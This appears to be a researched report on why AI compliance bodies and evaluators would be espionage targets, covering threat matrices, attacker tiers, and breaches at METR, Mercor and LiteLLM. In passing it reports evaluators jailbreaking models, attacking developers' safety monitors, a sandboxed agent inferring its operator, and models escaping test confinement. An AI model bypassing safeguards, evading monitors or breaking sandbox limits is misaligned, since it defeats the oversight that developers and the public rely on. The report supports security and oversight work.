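# AI compliance bodies as targets for espionage

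## What an AI compliance body would hold, and who would want it

An AI compliance body is an outside organisation that inspects confidential material from AI developers and reports whether they keep their safety commitments. The relevant developers are frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. No single body of this kind exists in December 2026, but outside organisations called evaluators already do parts of its work by testing models for a developer or a government.

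Suppose two competing AI developers each promise to hold back a model until certain safeguards work. Neither can see whether the other is keeping the promise, and neither will share its training records, because a competitor would want them. Publishing the records would be worse, since every other competitor could see them too. A compliance body that both developers accept could inspect each one's records and tell the other only whether the promise is being kept.

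In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for outside inspection. Public disclosure alone is not enough, they argue, because many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, and outsiders have good reason to distrust companies' assessments of themselves. They have in mind a market of private auditors rather than one body, but their list of what an auditor should see also applies to a compliance body: model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They also grade audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious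 deception by the company.

Rivals who suspect one another of cheating presumably want close to the highest level of assurance. Higher assurance requires deeper access, which largely explains the security problem. A body able to settle a dispute between rivals would have seen much of what each most wants to hide.

### The holdings

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it. They need only the computing power to run it and a description of its architecture, which they may be able to work out from the weights.

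A compliance body probably wouldn't need its own copy of a model's weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that evaluators can study a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Giving copies to outsiders has led to a leak before. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved external researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, cite this as their example of accidental exposure.

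Training methods are harder to contain than weights because an inspector who understands a method still knows it after leaving work, wherever the weights are kept. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), another RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues note that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance roughly every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one model, a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Some of the most valuable methods are small enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

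A compliance body would also hold a large volume of safety documents. At the fullest level of disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe, a developer shares complete internal evaluation reports, transcripts of staff attacking their own model (red-teaming), analyses of how well the safeguards hold, and the sets of hostile prompts used to train refusals. Even at the lowest level, the developer lists the vulnerabilities it knows about. Evaluation transcripts can also contain hazardous material, such as information about specific pathogens. An inspector checking promises about security would need the developer's security plans as well.

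Compute records show how much hardware a company is giving to each project, which reveals some of what it is building. The body would also learn about release plans, because anyone who tests a model before launch knows that a launch is near. The evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week to test it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which would give inspectors, and any spy with access to their email, about a month's notice of a launch.

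Finally, the body has secrets of its own. If it signs its reports digitally, it holds a private key, and anyone who copies that key can sign a false report with a signature that passes every check. It also has draft verdicts, which can show before publication that a developer is about to fail its assessment.

### Three depths of access

How much of this the body sees depends on the access it gets. Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels:

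- **Black-box:** the inspector can put questions to the model and read its answers, with only basic documentation.
- **Grey-box:** the inspector also sees some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and can train the model further on chosen data.
- **White-box:** the inspector has full access to the model's internal workings, along with comprehensive information about its training data, tests and safeguards. In the version that Hurel and colleagues adopt, this explicitly includes the weights.

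Deeper access to a model lets a compliance body find more problems, but it also reveals more about the model. Questioning alone has proved unreliable at detecting backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off), and it can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from output probabilities alone, so even the middle level of access can expose sensitive information.

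Information about a company may matter more to a compliance body than access to its models. Many safety commitments concern the company's conduct, such as whether it ran the tests, whether it acted on the results, and who approved the release. Questioning a model can't settle these matters, so a body could have fairly shallow access to the models and still hold a very sensitive archive.

### What each kind of material is worth to a thief

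The most systematic attempt to assess these risks is the Access–Risk Matrix, which Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026 for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It plots types of access against seven categories of threat. In *model theft*, an adversary gets a working copy of the model by taking its weights or training an imitation on its answers. *Capability reconstruction* means learning enough about the process to build something similar. *Model manipulation* is tampering with the model, and *safety bypass* is getting it to do what its safeguards should prevent. *Accidental exposure* can happen without an adversary. *Credential compromise* is the theft of logins, and *access persistence* is access that stays open after the work has ended. Both make the other threats worse.

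A high rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat. Medium means that it meaningfully helps, and low that its contribution is indirect or limited. Part of the matrix looks like this:

| Access to | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | n/a | High | Low |
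| Model internals (reading) | High | Medium | n/a | Medium | High |
| Model internals (changing) | Medium | n/a | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | n/a | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | n/a | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

The ability to change a model's internals ranks as the most dangerous access overall, and a compliance body could probably do without much of it. Training data rate high for the risk that a thief could reconstruct the model, even though they don't include the model itself, because they come with the pipeline, the methodology and the techniques for shaping behaviour.

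The row for evaluation results deserves the most attention because a compliance body would accumulate these results. Hurel and colleagues place access to them, along with simple querying, among the types of access with the lowest overall risk. A stolen test report can't be run like a stolen model, but it shows what a model can do, where its developer is heading and which defences are known to be weak. The developer's own threat models could also help an attacker choose a target. The row's only high rating is for accidental exposure.

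These ratings are expert judgement, and the taskforce calls them indicative. They draw on 39 experts, many of them in workshops held in late 2025, with support from Google, and they leave out government regulators. A larger limitation is that the matrix covers each type of access separately and has no row for an organisation that keeps several developers' results together. A thief who stole one developer's test reports would learn of a hole in that developer's filters. Reports from five developers would also let the thief compare them and start with the company that has the worst hole or the slowest repairs. The low overall rating therefore seems too low for a shared body, though nobody has measured by how much.

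### What an attacker would be after

An attacker who wants to copy AI capabilities would target a compliance body mainly for unreleased models, versions without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, and the methods behind them. The attacker would have little reason to go there to imitate a product already on sale, because anyone who can query a model can use distillation, which means collecting its outputs and training another model on them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said China-based AI companies were using distillation on American frontier models. China dismissed the claims, according to Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

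Another attacker might want information about weaknesses. A list of prompts that defeat a model's filters would help someone who wants to use the model in a cyberattack, and a critical review of a developer's network would help someone planning to break into it. Recent reports are worth much more than old ones because developers fix the weaknesses over time.

Spies already target people who work on AI policy to learn about plans. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a group that the security firm Proofpoint calls TA419 and links to China. In February 2026 the hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at a US think tank for feedback on the military use of the company's models. From July they posed as a former White House technology official and a former State Department economist, and invited experts to join a fictitious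 policy panel. They approached fewer than ten people. Proofpoint took the choice of targets as a sign of interest in how the United States makes AI policy rather than in stealing technology. China has repeatedly denied US hacking allegations. If a few outside experts were worth targeting, an organisation that knows release dates, compute budgets and pending verdicts surely would be too. Criminals could also use the verdicts. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and early word that a listed developer had failed an inspection would be worth money to a trader.

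The remaining aim is to alter or forge a verdict, which security people call an integrity attack. A false verdict could let a dangerous model out or hold up a competitor for weeks while the result was disputed, and secretly changing the underlying test records might do either without altering the final report. Even a suspicion of tampering would hurt the body, because rivals accept it only as long as they believe what it reports. This aim is peculiar to a body that issues verdicts, and it is the least studied of the aims described here. The RUSI matrix has no category for it, since its "model manipulation" category concerns the model and not the findings about it. In the RAND work, the 2024 report sets integrity outside its scope, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss it only where it affects secrecy.

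### Who the attackers are

RAND's five security levels, introduced in 2024, are the common scale for ranking attackers by strength. Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of operation that a set of defences should stop.

- **SL1** should stop amateurs, up to about one person with some training, a few days and $1,000.
- **SL2** should stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, on the order of one capable hacker with several weeks and $10,000.
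- **SL3** should stop criminal syndicates of perhaps ten experienced people with several months and $1 million, and also insiders, meaning people with legitimate access who steal, leak or alter material.
- **SL4** should stop most standard operations by leading intelligence services, with about 100 specialists, a year and $10 million, of which the most capable states can run more than 100 a year.
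- **SL5** could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations that those states care about most, with up to 1,000 specialists, several years and $1 billion.

RAND wrote the scale only for the theft of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to training methods in July 2026, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have begun turning its top level into a working standard in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). Applying the scale to a compliance body stretches it further, but allows a rough comparison of costs. The $10 million operation at SL4 costs about an eighth of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, and a state that already has the staff and tools spends less than $10 million on each extra target. On cost alone, an intelligence service would have reason to try even if the body held only one developer's secrets.

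Weaker attackers are also a threat. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could get in through exposed passwords, misconfigured systems or former employees. They worried most about staff who talk too freely, have been bribed or were planted. AI developers already face similar risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic told investors people using false identities had applied for jobs there. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles inside its offices, and Meta keeps its most advanced laboratory in a building that other staff cannot enter.

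A compliance body could add to the risk of espionage, even though the secrets already exist, spies are already after them, and the developers' own offices hold far more than any inspector would see. Thieves who find a developer harder to break into look for another way in, and RAND's list of these includes vendors with access to information and extra, less secure copies of sensitive data. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The body would also create new targets, since without it there would be no shared verdict and no key to sign it. Inspectors, auditors and regulators in other fields have collected rivals' secrets for decades, and intruders have got into a number of these organizations. Those cases may help show whether gathering the material in one place creates a new danger.

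## Evaluators and agencies that already see several AI developers' secrets

Two government institutes, one British and one American, and three private evaluators, METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, each already test models from more than one frontier developer, often before release. None of them has all the material a compliance body would need, but a thief who got into any of the five would probably get some information about several companies.

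### The two government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025 according to Hurel and colleagues, or more than 30 according to AISI itself. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and added Microsoft in May 2026.

These companies show the institute things that customers don't see. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it unpublished tools and details of their safeguards, according to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. When it tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, it also had "helpful-only" versions, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests. It could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, and it found more than a dozen vulnerabilities.

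OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that AISI's testers found a single attack pattern that got a later model, GPT-5.5, to produce forbidden hacking material across the malicious questions OpenAI had supplied. AISI then had both the questions and a working way to bypass the safeguards. AISI reported that by July 2026 it was also attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI systems, so it presumably knows where some of that monitoring is weak.

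The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. SecureWorld describes these five companies as every major American frontier developer, though they don't include Meta. Even so, CAISI is probably the closest thing today to a shared repository of American developers' secrets. Since 2025 it has also been responsible for looking for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, which gives foreign intelligence services a second reason to be interested in it. The two governments agreed in 2024 to share research insights and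 access to models, so what a developer gives to one institute may also reach the other.

Some of what the institutes learn is soon out of date. CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, under certain conditions, let an attacker remotely control a user's session and impersonate the user. Burges Salmon notes that CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time and that OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

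Outsiders can't easily tell how much either institute holds. In January 2026 a member of the UK Parliament asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The secrecy is sensible, since a list of holdings would help a spy choose when to strike, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how concentrated the secrets have become.

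What these bodies hold also depends on what developers are willing to share. Anthropic did not give AISI early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, launched in September 2026, but did give access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The company's reason is unconfirmed. British officials suspected a wider shift towards protectionism among American developers, and nothing in the report suggests that Anthropic doubted AISI's security.

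### The private evaluators

METR measures how large a task an AI agent can carry out on its own, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals, and Irregular tests models' hacking ability. OpenAI reports that since GPT-5, METR and Apollo have been able to read reasoning traces, the records of a model's intermediate reasoning, when they evaluate OpenAI's models. In September 2026, METR also published a pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Irregular runs simulated attacks with models before their public release, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, and ITPro has linked it to tests of models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

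Their access is still fairly shallow. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work at METR or Apollo, wrote in January 2026 that evaluators rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how a developer trained a model. The deepest arrangements they knew of, including those with the two government institutes, went no further than querying models (including helpful-only versions), reading the models' reasoning, seeing a limited number of internal documents, getting private assurances from the company and interviewing one employee.

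So a thief who broke into one of these organisations today would find little that helps to copy a model. The thief would be more likely to find weaknesses, unreleased models to query and hints about launch dates. More than these five organisations may hold developers' secrets, because developers and evaluators work under confidential contracts and some developers don't name their evaluators. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside assessments without saying who did them.

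### How well the present holders protect what they have

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes a two-week test of the institute's own defences. Its engineers used several leading AI models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its research platform. The test assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and tried to gain further permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

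The models found that an ordinary user could chain five steps to get into other users' workloads and data without those users doing anything. One model found this route for less than £150 in computing charges. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced one flagged some of it, such as repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials.

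The copy contained no real data, and AISI looked for the flaws itself and has fixed them. But the live platform had the same flaws, so for some time a malicious or bribed researcher, or anyone who had stolen a researcher's login, could have reached material well outside their own work. Even the amateurs at the bottom of RAND's security scale could afford the £150, though they would first need a login.

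In April 2026 AISI reported on an earlier experiment in which it placed an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, on the same research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation it was in, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research there. This is a concern for a body that tests rivals' models on shared systems, because one developer's model might pick up traces of work on another's.

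METR has published its confidentiality rules and its lapses. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". The rules cover its relationships with developers and any non-public access they give it. The main aim is to stop leaks through conversation and shared systems, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), though limiting who knows what also limits the harm an insider can do.

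In March 2026, a month after METR published that description, attackers stole a key that let them run publicly available models on METR's credits, as METR (2026) later disclosed. They used it for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits, which a developer had supplied free of charge, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. In May attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed anything sensitive, but it called them near-misses and put more money into security.

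The March theft looks more like ordinary crime than espionage. The damage was limited in large part because of which key the attackers got. Three weeks with a key to an unreleased model would have been much more serious, particularly if the model had no safeguards.

During cyber tests in summer 2026, AISI and Irregular each failed to confine models from more than one developer to the intended limits, as OpenAI (2026) and Irregular have acknowledged. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, made changes with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and resumed most testing by October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Nobody stole a developer's secrets in these incidents, but they suggest that running dangerous tests and keeping a secure archive are different skills, and a compliance body would need both.

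### What the law adds

A developer can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, as AISI found. Laws are now creating holders that developers can't turn away.

The European Commission has had the broadest powers since August 2026, when it could begin enforcing the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 and 92, it can demand a developer's technical documentation, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and request access that may extend to source code. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice also routinely send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models, redacted only where national security law requires it. Signatories also promise independent evaluators enough access to do their work. Hurel and colleagues explain that this includes, where appropriate, internal components and versions without safeguards.

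Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to request only strictly necessary data, to put "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures in place, and to delete data once they no longer need it. The deletion duty may be the most useful, because attackers cannot steal data that has already been deleted. It is much less clear which cybersecurity measures count as adequate. The code of practice has developers state which kinds of attacker their defences should stop, but Article 78 does not require the Commission to do the same.

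A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The agencies involved would have early access to several developers' models at once and would know about launches weeks ahead. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the agencies have any particular duty to protect that access, because the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November, according to The Information.

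State laws create smaller archives. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved a model in internal use. The largest developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. A spy would probably prefer the summaries, since they may concern models the public doesn't know about. The law exempts both kinds of document from public-records requests. It also requires the office to restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know and to guard them against unauthorised access, but doesn't specify how strong the protection must be.

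New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The state is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to handle these reports. Because the deadline is so short, the state could learn about a weakness while the developer is still trying to fix it.

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state. The auditors would then presumably hold the most sensitive material, and their contracts with the developers would matter a great deal. If most developers chose the same auditor, it would become something close to a shared compliance body without anyone having planned it.

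### What fuller audits would add

How many secrets such auditors would hold depends on how deep the audits go. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that illustrate the range. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it. The dates are their January 2026 estimates, and all but the first depend on further investment.

| Level | Length of audit | What the auditor sees | When feasible |
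|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers and reasoning from several versions of a model, output probabilities, some internal information | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs and data, compute records, past incidents, detailed safety arguments | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous access to internal messages about safety and security | Possibly early 2027 |
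| 4, very high | Continuous | Weights, training data and deployment settings open to inspection, with full access to the organisation and inspections at short notice | Possibly late 2027 |

The step from the first level to the second already matters to a thief, because compute records and training samples reveal how a developer builds its models, whereas most of what evaluators see today concerns how the finished model behaves. At the third level, an auditor would be reading some of the company's internal messages as they were written, and a spy on the auditor's staff could read them too.

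To protect developers' secrets, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do sensitive work in secure test environments, on monitored devices or at the developer's premises. They also borrow the idea of "clean teams" from company mergers. These teams examine a rival's confidential files and stay out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict. Different auditors could each see only part of the operation, and AI tools could summarise files too sensitive to share. Confidentiality agreements, liability for breaches and professional penalties would support these measures. Some of the technology is still immature. OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, has tested a system with Anthropic and AISI that protects both sides' material inside special hardware, but so far only on small models that are not in commercial use.

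Most of these measures control auditors' access to material that stays with the developer. The auditors would still have their own notes, draft findings and full reports, and would need to protect those themselves.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that developers who share an auditor may worry about information passing between them. They favour a large and varied pool of auditors, partly to make a single point of failure less likely, but their own account of product-safety testing gives some reason to doubt that the pool would stay large. New specialist laboratories appear in that field every year, yet a handful of big organisations dominate because accreditation, equipment and expertise cost less per job when spread over many customers. AI auditing has even fewer qualified people to draw on. From the third level of the proposal upwards, an oversight body would also receive the auditors'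 unredacted reports, which would put much of the material back in one place.

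## The 2026 breach at Mercor, a data supplier shared by AI developers

In March 2026 intruders stole data from Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies training data to several competing AI developers. The breach is the closest real case to a break-in at a shared compliance body. Mercor doesn't inspect developers, but it was doing confidential work for several frontier developers at once, and they all had to find out what they might have lost.

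### What Mercor did for the developers

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment business. It now hires doctors, lawyers, bankers, engineers and other specialists on contract to write and grade the material AI models learn from. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Google is also a customer.

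Developers want this work because they have already trained on most of the public web, which covers some professional skills poorly. In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter argues that specialist datasets are a large part of why models keep improving, and puts Mercor's payments to contractors at more than $1.5 million a day.

To get useful data, a developer has to tell its supplier what it wants. If it is teaching a model to review contracts, for example, someone has to decide which tasks to collect, what a good answer looks like and how many marks to take off for a missed clause. The supplier's contractors need at least some of those instructions to do the job, so the supplier learns a good deal about how the developer trains its models. A list of current projects would also show which skills each developer is working on next.

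The breach worried the developers more than an ordinary leak of personal data would have, because the thieves may have seen how developers choose their data, how they have it labelled and the training strategy behind both (The Next Web, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*, 2026). The Next Web argues that a competitor can rebuild a dataset but will find the method harder to copy.

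### The break-in

The intruders got in through LiteLLM, a free software library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or a service they rely on.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), traces the attack back one step further, to a security scanner called Trivy. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically on its own code, in the same environment that held the passwords for publishing new releases. Hackers who had tampered with the scanner obtained those passwords and used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. The versions were available for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed them.

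Programmers normally download LiteLLM millions of times a day, so the attack did a lot of damage in 40 minutes. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, puts the number of exposed organisations at more than 2,500. Security researchers attribute the attack to a group called TeamPCP. According to Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), Mercor was the first victim to publicly acknowledge a breach, and the intruders reportedly entered with a stolen login for Mercor's private network.

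In the first stage, TeamPCP gathered credentials from whoever installed the software, without targeting Mercor in particular, and could decide afterwards whose were worth using. A compliance body could lose credentials in the same way without any spy having singled it out, and the attackers would then find its credentials among the more interesting ones they had collected.

The same campaign may also have breached a regulator. The Next Web reports that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, attributed a breach at the European Commission to it. The Next Web doesn't mention any theft of AI developers' documents there, and the breach happened before the Commission could use its legal powers to demand such documents.

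After March, LiteLLM began separating the stages of its release process and replacing its permanent passwords with short-lived ones. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) disclosed that attackers got into the release process again in October and published another version that stole credentials. Users can protect themselves to some extent, and anyone who waited a day before installing new versions would have escaped the March attack. But they still depend on the security of people they have probably never heard of, as Mercor did when a weakness in a supplier's supplier exposed its data.

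### What Mercor confirmed and what the thieves claimed

At the end of March, Mercor confirmed only that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack, and its spokeswoman did not immediately answer questions about stolen data, according to Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. On 25 June, Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) told contractors that an intruder had been able to reach some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and had downloaded data. Mercor described its response as quick, although the intruder could have had access for up to a week.

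On the same day, Mercor (2026) published a summary of the investigation it had carried out with Google's security firm Mandiant and others. The company said the breach had affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had seen no fraud using that information. It also said the impact on customers' information was very limited, because many customers have the work done on their own platforms.

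The larger claims about the breach come from Lapsus$, an extortion gang. On 30 March, which Mercor gives as the last day of the intrusion, Lapsus$ announced that it had about four terabytes of the company's data and put the data up for sale. It allegedly asked $1 million for a non-exclusive copy. How Lapsus$ got the data is unclear, but researchers at the security firm Wiz think TeamPCP had begun working with the gang.

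The four-terabyte figure is safer to treat as a claim by the Lapsus$ gang. The Next Web attributes it to Mercor's own findings, but Mercor gave no total in either of its June statements, and Hartman and Nolan both trace the number to Lapsus$.

Hartman gives a breakdown of what Lapsus$ said it had:

| Claimed contents | Claimed size |
|---|---|
| Video interviews and identity documents | 3 terabytes |
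| Source code | 939 gigabytes |
| User database | 211 gigabytes |

These add up to slightly more than four terabytes, so if the gang was telling the truth, nearly all of the stolen data by volume was Mercor's own code and its contractors' personal files. The rest could still reveal a lot about the developers' work, because grading instructions are mostly text, and thousands of pages of them would fit into a gigabyte. The samples that Lapsus$ posted also appeared to include messages from Slack, the workplace chat service, and internal support tickets, where Mercor's staff might well have discussed customers' projects.

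The two sides' accounts are more compatible than they first appear. A lawsuit alleges that more than 40,000 people were exposed, which is a large number but under 1% of five million. Similarly, the theft of a few files could be a "very limited" loss to Mercor and a serious one for the developer whose methods they described. Mercor told each customer privately what the investigation had found about that customer's data, so the developers may know how serious their losses were. Outsiders have only the description from Mercor, which had an interest in making the damage sound small.

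If Mercor's explanation is right, the developers were lucky mainly because they had kept much of the work on their own systems. This is the most useful detail in the case for anyone designing a compliance body, because the intruder apparently had access for a week and still couldn't reach material that Mercor didn't store.

### How customers and contractors responded

Meta paused all work with Mercor within days, and a spokesman later confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal (Bindley, 2026, *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*). Meta ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, and Anthropic declined to comment.

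A resident of Hawaii filed the first class action on 1 April, and by 22 April Mercor faced at least seven. In addition to suing over the theft, the contractors accuse Mercor of monitoring their computers and sharing the results with clients, and of training AI models on recordings of their job interviews. Mercor disputes the claims and calls them speculative. The suits provide little evidence of what the developers lost, because the plaintiffs are contractors whose own data leaked.

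In its June summary Mercor wrote that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us" over the previous few months. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. Mercor's work for AI developers does seem to have grown overall, though. The Information obtained a financial document showing revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, with about 91% of it from companies that build AI models. 茄子 (2026) relays the figures in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that by July Mercor was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of the previous October.

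Mercor lost one very large customer because of the breach but kept growing. The other developers may have stayed because the private findings showed they had lost little, or because they needed the data too much to leave even if they were unhappy. Public information doesn't settle which. If customers stay with a supplier after a bad breach because they need it, the fear of losing business gives the supplier little reason to spend heavily on security beforehand. A compliance body that developers had to use by law would not have even that reason, so its security would have to come from rules or from its own sense of what it had to lose.

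After the breach, Mercor reviewed all the outside software it depends on, tightened its network controls, began replacing its passwords and keys regularly, and arranged round-the-clock monitoring. These are sensible measures against criminals, but they fall far short of the defences that RAND thinks would stop a leading intelligence service.

### From Mercor to Mythos

On 7 April, eight days after Lapsus$ advertised the stolen data, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic did not release it generally. Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could repair their own software first.

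A handful of other people got access to Anthropic's model Mythos on the same day. They belonged to a private group on Discord, a chat service, that gathered information about unreleased models. Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April after the group showed it screenshots and a live demonstration. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly used that person's access and guessed where the model was from how Anthropic had named things in the past. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that the group reportedly knew about Anthropic's practices from data that hackers had taken from Mercor.

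Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or touched its core systems, and its statement did not mention Mercor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model on launch* also leaves the Mercor connection out of its description of Bloomberg's report, and attributes the guess simply to familiarity with Anthropic's conventions. The link between the two incidents is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is thin.

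The harm seems to have been small. As far as anyone has reported, the group could use Mythos but had not copied its weights, and its members described themselves as curious. They reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks without attacking anyone with it, though a malicious group would have had the same access for just as long.

If the reported link is right, the case shows how a detail that looks worthless can help an attacker. No one would list the way a developer names its systems among its most valuable secrets, and it would barely count in RUSI's matrix. The detail came from one outside company and became useful when someone combined it with a contractor's login from another. A compliance body would collect many details like this, including the names of internal systems, the addresses of test servers and which employee approves what. Its inspectors would also have logins, so an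 intruder there might find both in one place.

Anthropic had little more than a week between the first public sign of the theft and the launch of Mythos. In that time it would have had to work out that a naming habit was among the things it needed to change. Mercor's own investigation took until June.

### Whether any state got the data

Kannegieter wrote soon after the breach that developers close behind the leaders, especially in China, would "surely" try to get Mercor's data. Kannegieter's first reason is price. At $1 million, a copy would cost less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day. That is also a tenth of the cost of the $10 million intelligence operation that RAND describes, and the buyer wouldn't need to hack anything. Kannegieter also cites American developers' complaints about Chinese distillation as a sign of how far Chinese companies would go to catch up.

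All of this is evidence of motive, but Kannegieter says outsiders don't know what leaked, including how much was finished training data or information about methods and how much was only about the contractors. A buyer might have paid $1 million for three terabytes of data and received only job interviews.

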